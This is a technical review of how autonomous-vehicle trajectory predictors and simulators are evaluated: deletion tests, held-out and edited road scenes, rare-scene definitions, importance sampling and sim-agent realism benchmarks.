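Deleting road users during training helped a little. Randomly dropping stationary ones while training a version of MultiPath++ reduced its average change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and improved its ordinary minADE from 0.900 to 0.819. In a separate experiment, using the human labels to drop only non-causal road users reduced the change from 0.150 to 0.138 metres. More training data had a larger effect, reducing the change from 0.448 metres with a tenth of the data to 0.226 with all of it.

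### The same test on newer predictors

Jost and colleagues repeated the two main deletions on MTR and EDA, another recent transformer. The table gives the average change in minADE as a percentage of its original value.

| Predictor | Tested by | All causal deleted | All non-causal deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | Roelofs and colleagues | 41% | 38% |
| Scene Transformer | Roelofs and colleagues | 27% | 27% |
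| Wayformer | Roelofs and colleagues | 31% | 26% |
| MTR | Jost and colleagues | 62% | 13% |
| EDA | Jost and colleagues | 73% | 17% |

The newer predictors depend much more on the road users that people consider relevant. This revises the 2022 finding, though the size of the improvement is uncertain. In *Curb Your Attention*, Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024) measured a change of about 20% for MTR after deleting non-causal road users, so details of training and testing clearly affect the result.

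The Shapley values were less favourable, with causal road users only slightly more likely than chance to improve MTR's forecast. This is consistent with the deletion test, which measures how much a forecast changes, whether for better or worse. MTR's forecasts depend heavily on causal road users, but including those users often makes the forecasts less accurate.

### Objections to deletion

Deleting a car can leave an unnatural scene, such as a queue with a gap in it or a driver who brakes for no visible reason. A predictor may then fail because the scene is strange, and that failure is weak evidence of how it handles real traffic. Roelofs and colleagues acknowledge that distribution shift may explain part of their result. This objection applies less to RemoveNoncausalEqual, which leaves most of the traffic in place and produced a much smaller change. But real streets are sometimes nearly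 empty, and a predictor should not forecast a turn off a straight road there either.

When a model takes camera images, testers can measure how much the editing itself affects it. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) erased pedestrians from real images and filled in the background. An independent detector found the pedestrian in every original image but in only 8.5% of the edited ones. To check whether the filled-in patches affected the models, the team pasted similar patches onto empty road. This had 5% to 17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian.

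Their results point to the opposite fault from the one in CausalAgents. They tested six end-to-end models on 246 scenes, each at the recorded speed and with the speed input set to 4 and 8 metres per second. In 787 of the resulting cases, the path planned without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. Putting the pedestrian back produced a clear avoiding response in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). Most of them use an altered speed, which may not match what the cameras show, but the result was similar at the recorded speed, with one avoiding response in 53 cases. The plans also cover only 2.5 seconds.

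Human labels can also miss indirect influence. If the first car in a queue brakes, the ego vehicle at the back soon has to brake too, but labellers following the CausalAgents instructions were expected to mark only the car directly ahead. Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, add that road users who are individually irrelevant may matter as a group. In their simulations, the ego agent often changed its path when more than two such neighbours were removed together. The recorded path may therefore be wrong once several road users are deleted, and the benchmark may count some sensible changes in the prediction as errors.

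Rahimi and colleagues measured each pedestrian's true effect without labels by rerunning simulated crowds with that pedestrian removed. Recent predictors were already fairly insensitive to irrelevant pedestrians, but they underestimated the effect of relevant ones, especially those who had an indirect effect through someone else. The team concludes that this is the predictors' main weakness. The simulated pedestrians follow simple avoidance rules and can't see behind themselves, so the finding may not carry over to cars, though it agrees with Yang and colleagues' results on real images.

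*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also avoids human labels. It uses physics to classify whether an object could affect the ego vehicle, based on the object's type, the time to a possible collision and its overlap with the vehicle's path. It then deletes objects one at a time inside SparseDrive, an end-to-end model. Relevant objects had 9.5 times as much influence as irrelevant ones on average, but in some individual frames an irrelevant object moved the plan as much as a relevant one. The rule is consistent, but it too can miss indirect influence, such as that of a lorry on a side street that is about to force a cyclist into the ego vehicle's lane.

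A changed forecast may also be harmless. A shift of 0.1 metres will rarely affect the planner, and the new forecast may describe something else the driver could reasonably have done. Conversely, deleting a road user could leave minADE unchanged but reverse the ranking of two modes, which may affect the planner. Running the planner on the forecasts from before and after the deletion and comparing the ego vehicle's paths addresses both problems. Tests of end-to-end models already compare paths, because the path is the model's output. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also let the model drive in simulation and found that removing other vehicles made its driving worse.

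### Use in a release decision

These tests are most useful for finding faults. A company can run them on recordings it already has, sort the scenes by how much the output changes, and have engineers inspect the largest changes. An engineer can see that a forecast of a right turn on a straight road is wrong without settling what "causal" means. Because retraining can change which road users a predictor relies on, the company should repeat the tests for every release.

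A pass mark would be harder to justify, because a predictor that ignores all other road users would get a perfect score for robustness to non-causal deletion, as Ahmadi and colleagues point out. They designed a predictor that filters out road users it classifies as irrelevant. Its change after deletion was between 10% and 16%, compared with 21.5% for MTR, but its minADE was 7% to 15% higher. Guo and colleagues point out that a predictor could also get a perfect score without improving if the developer's repair hides exactly the objects that the test deletes, because deleting them would then change nothing.

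A fair test would therefore also need to check that the predictor responds correctly when a relevant road user is removed from the scene. Recordings don't show the correct response, because the ego vehicle drove with that road user present. Testers can simulate the correct response, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulated behaviour is.

Deletion might have exposed the fault behind Cruise's 2023 bus collision, since removing the inferred front section of the bus from the input would have changed the forecast sharply. But Cruise would have needed a scene that triggered the fault, because deletion can only show what a predictor relies on in the scenes a company already has.

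## Tests on unusual scenes and unfamiliar roads

Most tests of a predictor, including deletion tests, need recorded scenes. This is a problem for rare scenarios, because once a scene is recorded, developers can train on it, and it no longer represents situations the predictor has never encountered.

Some teams collect unusual scenes. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) compares end-to-end models on one such collection. Models that write out their reasoning did better there than conventional ones such as UniAD, but most average scores were still in the range for ignoring the driving instruction or choosing the wrong speed. Other teams train on one dataset and test on another. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) did this with Argoverse 2 and Waymo's dataset. One model's error rose by 61.5%,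 and some models changed rank. However, datasets can also differ in their sensors and labelling, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase in error comes from unfamiliar traffic.

A third approach is to create unfamiliar scenes from a single dataset, either by withholding some of it from training or by editing it. *Forecasting the Past* (2026), for example, withholds certain manoeuvres and checks whether a program can recognise them as unfamiliar.

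### Withholding combinations

*LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) gives each road user in Waymo's dataset two labels, one for its "ego" context and one for its "social" context. Here "ego" means the road user whose path the network forecasts, not the self-driving car. The ego context describes that road user's own situation, such as its speed, its lane and the distance to a stop sign or crosswalk. The social context describes the others around it, including how fast they are approaching and whether their paths will cross.

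Software generated the labels. For each road user, it computed hundreds of such features from the 1.1 seconds before the forecast, and a small network compressed them to 16 numbers for the ego context and 16 for the social context. A clustering algorithm then grouped the results into 11 ego contexts and 11 social contexts, giving 121 possible pairings for each type of road user.

For example, an ego context might be "waiting at a stop sign" and a social context "a cyclist crossing close in front". In the closed-world test, the training data contain cars waiting at stop signs and cars with a cyclist crossing close in front, but never both at once. In the harder open-world test, at least one context is missing from training. The team withheld the contexts in which a Kalman filter made the largest errors, because a physics-only forecast does worst when road users do something unexpected.

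They trained a small version of MTR, the transformer from the earlier driving tests, and averaged the change over three error scores. Error on the withheld scenes was 5.0% higher than on familiar ones in the closed-world test, which used new combinations of familiar contexts, and 14.7% higher in the open-world test, which used new contexts. By the Kalman measure, both sets of withheld scenes were about 20% harder than the familiar ones, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain why the open-world gap is so much larger.

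Stoler and colleagues then added a set of small sub-networks that the model mixes in different proportions depending on the two contexts. They also made the network estimate how difficult each forecast is. They report that these changes reduced the gaps to 2.8% and 11.5%.

These figures compare the improved model's error on withheld scenes with the *original* model's error on familiar ones. Using the improved model's error for both gives gaps of about 7.2% and 12.8%. In the closed-world test, the gap grew because the model improved more on familiar scenes than on withheld ones. On withheld scenes, its minFDE fell by only about 3%, from 4.99 to 4.84 metres in the closed-world test and from 5.15 to 5.01 metres in the open-world test.

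### A standard set of shifts

Researchers have withheld scenes on many different grounds, which makes their results hard to compare. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, propose a common recipe. One function describes each scene, a second uses the description to decide which scenes to withhold, and everything else stays the same. They applied it to about 45,000 Waymo scenes to make three benchmarks:

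- BackgroundAgents withholds the 15% of scenes with the most road users that the CausalAgents labellers considered irrelevant. It then deletes those road users from the withheld scenes.
- EgoSafeShift withholds the 15% with the highest score for safety relevance, such as scenes where several others are about to cross the ego vehicle's path.
- Environments converts each road map into a network of connected points, groups similar maps, and withholds the groups that differ most clearly from the rest.

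The team tested four transformers and a simple baseline network that receives only the ego vehicle's past motion, without a map or other traffic. The table shows how much minFDE changed between familiar and withheld scenes.

| Predictor | Random split | BackgroundAgents | EgoSafeShift | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +1% | +12% | +3% | −5% |
| Autobot | −1% | +27% | +21% | +37% |
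| Scene Transformer | +1% | +23% | +8% | +17% |
| Wayformer | +1% | +21% | +11% | +8% |
| MTR | 0% | +21% | +11% | +8% |

The baseline never receives data on other road users, so deleting them cannot affect it, yet its error rose by 12% on BackgroundAgents. The crowded scenes must therefore be harder for some other reason, and perhaps half of the transformers' drop in performance is unrelated to the deletions. All four transformers also did worse on the withheld roads in Environments, even though these are mostly long, straight corridors, which are simpler than the roads in the training data. The baseline did slightly better on them.

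Navarro and colleagues score each model on quality, which compares its errors with the baseline's, and on stability, which compares them with the model's own errors after a random split. The two rankings were almost reversed, so a small drop in accuracy on the withheld scenes is a poor reason to choose a predictor. The baseline was the most stable but by far the least accurate, with a minFDE of 8 to 13 metres on those scenes, against 2 to 3 metres for Wayformer.

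Navarro and colleagues also measured how often a forecast path came within 25 centimetres of another road user's true path. On EgoSafeShift, this rate rose by between 21% and 45% for the transformers, although their distance errors grew less than on BackgroundAgents. Traffic is probably closer together in these scenes, so we would expect some increase even if a predictor stayed equally accurate, but the baseline's rate rose by only 8%. Three of the four transformers also had more of these near-collisions than the baseline after an ordinary random split. Navarro and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of large models has not brought a matching improvement in measures more closely related to safety.

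The team trained each model only once per benchmark, so small differences between rows may be chance.

### Changing the road

Withheld scenes still come from recorded roads. In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (2021), Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues instead bent the road ahead of the car in scenes from the Argoverse dataset, which covers parts of Pittsburgh and Miami.

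Each edit moves every point of the map sideways by an amount that depends on how far ahead it is. If $s_x$ is the distance ahead and $s_y$ the sideways position, the new point is

$$\tilde{s}=\bigl(s_x,\; s_y+f(s_x-b)\bigr),$$

where $f$ is zero for negative values and $b$ is 5 metres. The road therefore stays the same up to 5 metres ahead of the car and changes only beyond that. The function $f$ produces a single bend, two opposite bends or a series of ripples. In one of the team's examples, $f(x)=0.002x^3$ for the first 10 metres, after which the road continues straight at its new angle. By then it has turned by about 31 degrees.

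A bend is only a fair test if a car could drive round it. The maximum speed on a curve of radius $R$ is $\sqrt{\mu g R}$, where $g$ is gravity and $\mu$ is the friction between tyre and road, which the team set to 0.7. The tightest part of the example bend has a radius of about 13 metres, so the limit is about 21 mph. If the recorded car was going faster, the program slowed its past motion to the limit. To check that the edited roads were drivable, the team ran a rule-based model that follows the centre of the lane and obeys the physics of steering. It stayed on the road in almost every edited scene.

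For each scene and predictor, the program then tried up to 60 edits and kept the one that put the largest share of the forecast off the road. On the original scenes, at most 2% of forecasts left the road at any point, mostly because of map errors. On the edited scenes, 63% of forecasts left the road for WIMP, 66% for LaneGCN and 82% for DATF, three leading predictors of the time.

Because the program searched for the worst edit, these figures don't show how often a predictor would fail on a typical bend. With only the gentlest edits, LaneGCN's predictions left the road in 8% of scenes. The edited scenes are also possible rather than likely, because the car is slowed only to the limit of its grip. Most drivers would slow down well before such a bend, and a predictor could normally use that braking as a clue. But the failures aren't specific to one network. WIMP also failed in 61% of the scenes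 where LaneGCN failed, and DATF failed in 82% of them.

Bahari and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to rely on the car's past motion, because it shows where the car will go in most training scenes. This fits the finding by Makansi and colleagues that almost all of a predictor's accuracy came from the road user's own past motion. When a bend is edited into the road, past motion no longer shows where the car will go, so the predictor has to use the map.

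To find out whether such roads exist, the team took 20,000 map squares, 200 metres on a side, from each of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico. They searched these for the closest matches to their edited scenes and ran the predictor on them. Its predicted paths left the road at real locations in all four places, so the problem is not limited to the edited scenes. However, the team reports only individual examples, including some where the predictor succeeded, and gives no failure rate. The matches are also only partial, and the team measured similarity using LaneGCN's own map-reading component.

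Newer predictors have the same weakness. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 66% for the transformer HPTR. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) averages over edits of different kinds and strengths instead of picking the worst, which better reflects typical behaviour. On Argoverse 2, the off-road score rose about fourfold for Autobot and sixfold for Wayformer, though from low starting values.

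### Repairs, and what they cost

Training on edited scenes reduced LaneGCN's off-road rate from 66% to 46% without making the model less accurate on the original scenes. But the test used the same three kinds of bend as the training, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform on other unfamiliar roads.

Changing the predictor's design works much better on this test. *Stay on Track* (2023) describes each vehicle's position by its distance along the lane and its offset from the lane's centre. A curved road becomes straight in these coordinates, and off-road forecasts fall by over 90%. Abouelazm and colleagues use the map to find the left and right boundaries of every direction the vehicle may legally take. Their network then predicts only how to blend the two boundaries into a path and how fast the vehicle will travel along it. This reduced the off-road rate from 66% to 1%.

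A predictor that can only forecast legal paths passes the test because its design rules out the errors being counted. But the same restriction prevents it from forecasting some of the rarest and most dangerous behaviour, such as a driver coming the wrong way or mounting the kerb. A safer design might keep this predictor for normal traffic and add a second forecast, based on physics alone, for vehicles that have already broken the rules.

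Other research makes small changes to a vehicle's observed path instead of the road. *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) found that current predictors are vulnerable to these changes as well. These results are harder to interpret, because the correct forecast may change too. *Stay on Track* gives the example of a vehicle that swerves within its lane, where it could be quite reasonable to predict that it will cross into the opposite lane. The correct forecast is clearer when the road is edited, since a driver will nearly always follow the bend. Separate work on certified robustness tries to prove how far such small changes can move a forecast.

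### What counts as rare

All these tests depend on somebody deciding which scenes are unusual. Many researchers simply take the scenes with the largest prediction errors. Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, object that this depends on the model, since a scene that one predictor gets badly wrong may be easy for another. They also point out that a scene can be rare but easy to predict, or common but dangerous. They therefore use three definitions:

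- Prediction error is the minFDE of a fixed older predictor, Trajectron++.
- Collision risk is high when another road user is close and approaching fast.
- State complexity is a weighted sum of the largest jerk, meaning the rate at which acceleration changes, and the fastest rate of turning.

The choice of definition matters because the definitions pick out almost entirely different trajectories. When the top 5% of trajectories in the nuScenes dataset were selected by each definition, any two groups shared between 1.4% and 5.7% of their combined members, compared with about 2.6% for two groups chosen at random. The overlap between the error and risk groups was 1.4%, so a test set of the highest-error trajectories would contain fewer of the riskiest ones than a random sample of the same size.

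Part of the reason may be the way the team measures risk. For a road user at position $c_j$ with velocity $v_j$, and a target at $c$ with velocity $v$, the risk is the largest value over time of

$$\frac{\bigl[-(c_j-c)\cdot(v_j-v)\bigr]_+}{\lVert c_j-c\rVert^2},$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. For two vehicles heading straight at each other, this is the closing speed divided by the distance, or one over the time to collision. But the formula ignores whether they would actually hit each other. Two cars that pass safely in opposite lanes, each at 15 metres per second and with their centres 3.5 metres apart, can reach a value of 4.3, as if they were a quarter of a second from a crash. Some of the "riskiest" trajectories may therefore be ordinary oncoming traffic.

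Results for risky scenes vary between predictors. The same group's earlier predictor, reported in *AMD* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025), had a smaller final error at six seconds for the riskiest 1% of trajectories (0.72 metres) than for all trajectories (0.88 metres). SAIL had a larger error for the riskiest 1% (1.50 metres) than for all trajectories (0.88 metres).

Behaviour is the easiest of the three to measure consistently, because this requires neither a model nor other road users. But a sharp turn into a quiet side street scores higher than a van drifting slowly into the ego vehicle's lane. For a release decision, collision risk is closest to what the public cares about, as long as the measure checks whether the paths actually conflict. A company should still report the other two separately, because a scene can be dangerous for the ego vehicle even if it wasn't dangerous for the human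 driver in the recording.

### Training for the hardest 1%

SAIL is also a training method. It gives extra weight to trajectories that are unusual by any of the three definitions, and trains the network to represent similar rare manoeuvres in similar ways. On the 1% of nuScenes trajectories that Trajectron++ forecast worst, SAIL's final position error two seconds ahead was 1.58 metres, 28.8% lower than that of the next-best method tested.

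That comparison leaves out AMD, which had already reached 1.66 metres, so the gain over the group's earlier work is about 5%. Testing a new predictor on scenes where another model failed also makes it look better than it is. Even a predictor that is no better overall will tend to do well on those scenes, because it makes its mistakes on different ones.

Rao and colleagues address this by also testing each predictor on its own worst 1% of trajectories, this time over six seconds and with five modes. SAIL still came first, but its final error was 17.21 metres, compared with an average of 2.42 metres over all trajectories, and was only 8.4% lower than the next-best result. When even the closest of five forecasts is off by 17 metres, the planner has no useful warning of what the road user will do.

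More training on rare examples may not fix many of these cases. In the failures that Rao and colleagues show, SAIL forecasts that a vehicle will keep going, but the vehicle brakes for something hidden from view or stops at a junction where the model has no information about the traffic signal. The network can't infer a red light from inputs that don't include it, however much weight training gives to such scenes.

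### Situations somebody thought of

LongComp and ControlledShifts regroup recorded scenes by features that researchers chose, and the road edits use three shapes of bend. A predictor that does well on these tests has shown that it can handle some kinds of novelty that researchers anticipated. None of the tests would have produced the pickup towed backwards in Phoenix unless the recordings already contained a similar scene.

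Like deletion tests, these tests are better for finding faults than for setting a pass mark, especially once developers know the tests and can train for them. A company could partly guard against this by having a separate team choose the withheld scenes and edits and keep them secret until the predictor is finished.

Even then, a 14.7% rise in error or a 66% off-road rate can't be converted into failures per mile, because researchers choose which contexts to withhold and how sharply to bend the road. Good and Turing's method can estimate the combined rate of faults that nobody has seen yet from driving on real roads, because a car there meets unusual scenes as often as they occur.

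## Simulating rare events with learned road users

A simulator can produce dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road. If testers know how much more often, they can correct for the difference and estimate how frequently the car would crash in ordinary traffic. This method, called importance sampling, needs a model of ordinary traffic, which is usually the same kind of network as the predictor under test, trained on the same kind of recordings.

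### Importance sampling

Let $x$ be everything that the other road users do in one simulated drive, and let $p(x)$ be its probability in natural traffic. The basic method estimates the crash probability $P$ by drawing $n$ drives from $p$ and counting the crashes. The standard error is about $1/\sqrt{nP}$ as a fraction of $P$, so a 10% standard error requires about 100 crashes. If the crash probability is one in a million, that means about 100 million drives.

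Importance sampling draws the drives from a riskier distribution $q$ and multiplies each crash by a weight of $p(x)/q(x)$:

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}_A(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},\qquad x_i\sim q,$$

where $\mathbb{1}_A(x_i)$ is 1 if drive $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose $q$ raises the crash probability to one in 100 and every crash has the same weight, 0.0001. Then 10,000 drives produce about 100 crashes, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or one in a million. The standard error is again about 10%, for a ten-thousandth of the work.

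This saving depends on the weights being similar. Suppose half the risk comes from cars cutting in and half from cyclists running red lights, and $q$ makes only the cut-ins more common. A cyclist crash then has about a 0.5% chance of appearing in 10,000 drives. The estimate will almost always be half the true value, and it will look precise because the cut-in crashes all have similar weights. If a cyclist crash appears, its weight is about 1 and the estimate jumps to roughly 100 times the true value. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions is correct, but any single test is likely to be wrong.

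An error in $p$ is worse, because more drives don't reduce it. Suppose drivers run the red light at some junction once in 1,000 approaches, but the traffic model estimates once in 10,000. If the simulator makes it happen in one drive in ten, each resulting crash should get a weight of 0.01 but gets 0.001. The estimated rate of these crashes is then a tenth of the true rate. The standard error also shrinks to a tenth, so the result looks as precise as a correct one. If the model gives the behaviour a probability of zero, these crashes get a weight of zero.

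Small errors in $p$ can compound into large ones, because the probability of a drive is the product of the probabilities of many successive decisions. If a dangerous manoeuvre takes ten decisions and the model assigns each one 80% of its true probability, it assigns the whole manoeuvre about 11% of its true probability.

### Dense reinforcement learning

A good $q$ is hard to write by hand. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to produce one.

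In their highway simulations, each background vehicle has 33 options every tenth of a second: a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations. If every vehicle departed from natural behaviour at every step, the weight would be a product of thousands of ratios and vary enormously. The team therefore lets the vehicles drive naturally almost all the time. When a separate calculation shows a risk of a crash within about a second, the network sets the probability that one selected vehicle makes an adversarial manoeuvre, such as cutting in.

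The network learned through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. After each crash it received a penalty, which was larger if the crash had a larger weight. A large weight means that the simulator produces the crash too rarely compared with natural traffic, so the penalty pushes the network towards more even weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because very few moments in a drive contain information about crashes. Feng and colleagues removed the uninformative moments from the training data and joined up the rest, which is why they call the method "dense". For a two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of the time steps.

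The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Car | Tests in natural traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | Simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | Simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout | Simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway test track | Real | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
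| Urban test track | Real | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The real car was a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It drove on two test tracks in Michigan while the simulator supplied virtual traffic, so the crashes did no damage.

For the two-lane highway, the team also ran 234 million drives in natural traffic. The crash rate, types and severities matched the weighted estimates within the precision of the test, which is strong evidence that the method recovers the simulator's own crash rate. Crashes were about 20,000 times more common in the trained traffic, but uneven weights meant that testing was only 2,100 times faster. With even weights, about 9,400 drives would have been enough.

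The much larger speed-up for the real car was not checked this way. Nobody could run 25 million track tests, so that number must have been calculated from the estimated crash rate. Reaching this precision takes at least about 25 crashes, so about one in six of the 156 tests must have ended in a virtual collision. A sample that small could easily miss a kind of crash that the network had not learned to provoke, like those involving cyclists in the example above.

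Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the expected result is the same as in their simulated natural traffic. They assume that this traffic represents the real world because it comes from recorded driving. Liu and Feng, who both worked on the *Nature* paper, are more cautious in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024). They write that errors in simulated behaviour can make a self-driving car look safer or more dangerous than it is, and that the scarcity of rare events in the data hampers both models that simulate drivers and models that predict them.

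### Simulated drivers are trajectory predictors

A learned road user, or sim agent, is a simulated driver, cyclist or pedestrian controlled by a model trained on recorded traffic. The model is a trajectory predictor run in a loop. At each step, it forecasts what the road user might do next, and the simulator carries out one of those forecasts. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert et al., 2023) introduced Waymo's public benchmark for such models and reports that every first-year entry built mainly on existing motion prediction methods. Most started from MTR, and Waymo's own baseline used Wayformer, so the sim agents came from the same designs that other researchers test as predictors.

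Testing is partly circular when the predictor and the simulated drivers learn from the same data. Suppose drivers in a certain lane turn across the ego vehicle's path 1% of the time, but the data contain too few examples, and both the predictor and the simulated drivers learn a rate of 0.1%. The simulated drivers then turn as often as the predictor forecasts, so a check in the simulator would confirm the predictor's probability even though it is ten times too low. Importance sampling can make the turn happen more often in simulation, but it then weights the resulting crashes using the same mistaken 0.1%.

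Simulation is still a partly independent test when the simulated drivers learned from the same recordings as the predictor. It tests whether the planner can cope with the forecasting errors that do occur, and it includes the ego vehicle's effect on other traffic, which recordings lack. Developers can make the test more independent by training the simulated drivers on different data, such as recordings from roadside cameras. Using a different network on the same recordings helps less, because the rare events are still missing.

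### How the benchmark scores realism

Waymo's *Sim Agents* page defines a simulator as realistic if its driving scenarios have the same distribution as those in the real world. For each scene, the simulator receives about one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The scoring program then computes ten measures for the road users, including speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. For each measure, it builds a histogram of the simulated values and looks up the probability of the recorded ones. If $\hat q_j$ is the histogram for measure $j$ and $y_{j,t}$ the recorded value at step $t$, the score for that measure is

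$$m_j=\exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \hat q_j(y_{j,t})\right).$$

The overall score is a weighted average over measures and scenes. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists a score of 0.399 for road users that simply keep their speed and direction, and 0.833 for the recording replayed 32 times. Even the recording scores below 1 because each histogram pools values from all the time steps. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 on the benchmark's 2024 version for SUMO, a simulator with hand-written driving rules.

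The best learned road users now score close to 0.79. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) reports 0.7865 for its model and lists three others within 0.001 of it. Waymo held no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page.

These scores show progress in simulating ordinary traffic over a few seconds, but they are weak evidence about how road users respond to an unfamiliar car. The highest reference score belongs to a replay, which doesn't respond to anything. Entrants also supply the model that drives the ego vehicle, and the benchmark scores it on how closely it imitates recorded driving. In a safety test, the company's own planner drives instead. When Pourkeshavarz and colleagues used two outside planners on nuPlan, the share of time that road users spent off the road rose from 6% to about 13%.

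Rare behaviour also barely affects the score. If simulated drivers crashed once in every 1,000 eight-second runs at 30 mph, their crash rate would be roughly 8,000 times the US average that Feng and colleagues cite. These crashes would lower the collision measure by about 0.001 and, because that measure has a 25% weight, the overall score by about 0.00025. Similarly, a simulator that never produces a behaviour found in one scene in 10,000 loses at most about 0.0001.

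Errors in the recordings are much larger than these differences. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse examined 5,000 scenes from Waymo's dataset. On average, 4.2% of the recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. The collisions are almost certainly labelling errors. A simulated driver that copied the recordings perfectly, but without any collisions or road departures, would score only 0.72 and rank 35th out of 36. Near the top of the leaderboard, a higher score may therefore partly reflect a better match to labelling errors.

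Montali and colleagues point out that some entries discard simulated futures that contain collisions. Real drivers sometimes collide, so this removes some of the behaviour a safety test needs. It can also remove crashes that the ego vehicle caused, which makes the vehicle look safer than it is. No road user may enter the scene after the simulation starts, so the benchmark also does not cover a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

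### Waymo's generative world model

In February 2026 Waymo announced a simulator that draws on more than driving records. It is a world model, a network that generates what comes next in an environment, and here that includes how the scene changes in response to the car's actions. Waymo (2026) built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied set of videos, and trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar data.

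Engineers can control the simulation by setting the car's driving inputs, by setting the layout of the scene and the behaviour of other road users, or by describing what they want in words. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into camera and lidar data. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a reckless driver leaving the road, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and an elephant. Waymo says the model lets engineers explore situations that its fleet has never directly observed.

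Waymo describes the results as highly realistic. It says they stay more realistic than reconstructions of recorded scenes when the simulated car takes a very different route from the recorded one. However, it gives no measurements of realism, does not explain how it checks the generated data, and reports no results from driving in these simulations.

The world model probably makes testing less circular, since it learned about unusual objects from general video rather than from Waymo's own recordings. This helps most with testing perception. It helps much less with estimating crash rates, because the videos people make and share are not a random sample of traffic. Tornadoes, for example, may be far more common in the training videos than on real roads, so the model supplies no usable $p$. Also, if an engineer specifies how other road users behave, the test is only as realistic as the engineer's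 idea of what they would do.

Some checks don't require recordings of the rare event. Waymo could generate lidar data from the camera images of an ordinary recorded drive and compare it with what the lidar measured. It could repeat this with unusual objects on a closed course. Close matches would make the generated sensor data more credible, but they would not show how a panicking driver behaves in a flood.

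### Checking a simulator against crashes

The most direct way to check a simulator's rare events is to compare them with crash records. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) did this in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* for a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where they had roadside sensors, crash videos and police reports.

In one study, learned drivers behaved realistically in normal traffic but crashed far too often, because the training data contained almost no dangerous situations. The researchers added a program that detects conflicts between the simulated paths. It lets some conflicts proceed and passes the others to a second network, which steers the vehicles apart. The researchers set the probability of letting a conflict proceed so that the simulated crashes matched the real ones. The simulator then produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres,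 compared with 1.21 in reality.

The close match in crash rate is weak evidence, because the team tuned the simulator to produce it. The simulator also reproduced the severity of crashes and the timing of near misses, which is more convincing if the tuning did not use those figures. But this kind of check requires a place with many recorded crashes, and a street with one serious crash every few years has too few. This roundabout has the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan, and its rate per kilometre is about 100 times the national average that Feng and colleagues cite.

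Without crash records, testers can still check how much uncertainty in $p$ affects the estimated crash rate. Changing $p$ alters only the weights, so they can recompute the estimate without running new drives. If making red-light running ten times more common raises the total crash rate by 2%, better data on how often it happens would hardly change the result. If the crash rate doubles instead, the company needs that data before it can rely on the estimate.

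Road miles can also put an upper limit on $p$. If Waymo's fleet had never encountered a particular behaviour in 271 million miles, the $3/r$ rule would put its rate below about one in 90 million miles. If the car crashed in a tenth of simulated encounters with that behaviour, the behaviour would cause less than one crash in 900 million miles. This method works only for behaviours that somebody has thought of and that the fleet's sensors would have recognised. The one-in-ten figure depends on how realistically the simulated driver behaves once the encounter begins.

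### Finding faults without knowing their rate

Developers can reasonably reply to these doubts that simulation can find a fault even if it can't measure how often the fault would occur. Waymo presents its world model mainly as a way to prepare for rare situations before the car meets them on the road. If the car drives into a simulated truck that any competent driver would have avoided, engineers have a fault to fix, whether such trucks appear once in a million miles or once in a billion.

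Some evidence suggests that deliberately dangerous scenes reveal more about a planner's safety than ordinary ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which uses crash statistics to pick a plausible dangerous interaction and then guides a traffic generator to produce it. CrashSim's collection of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes showed differences in safety between five planners more clearly than ordinary recorded scenes did. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues steered one road user towards the planner-controlled car and produced a collision rate of 42%, compared with 36% for an earlier simulator.

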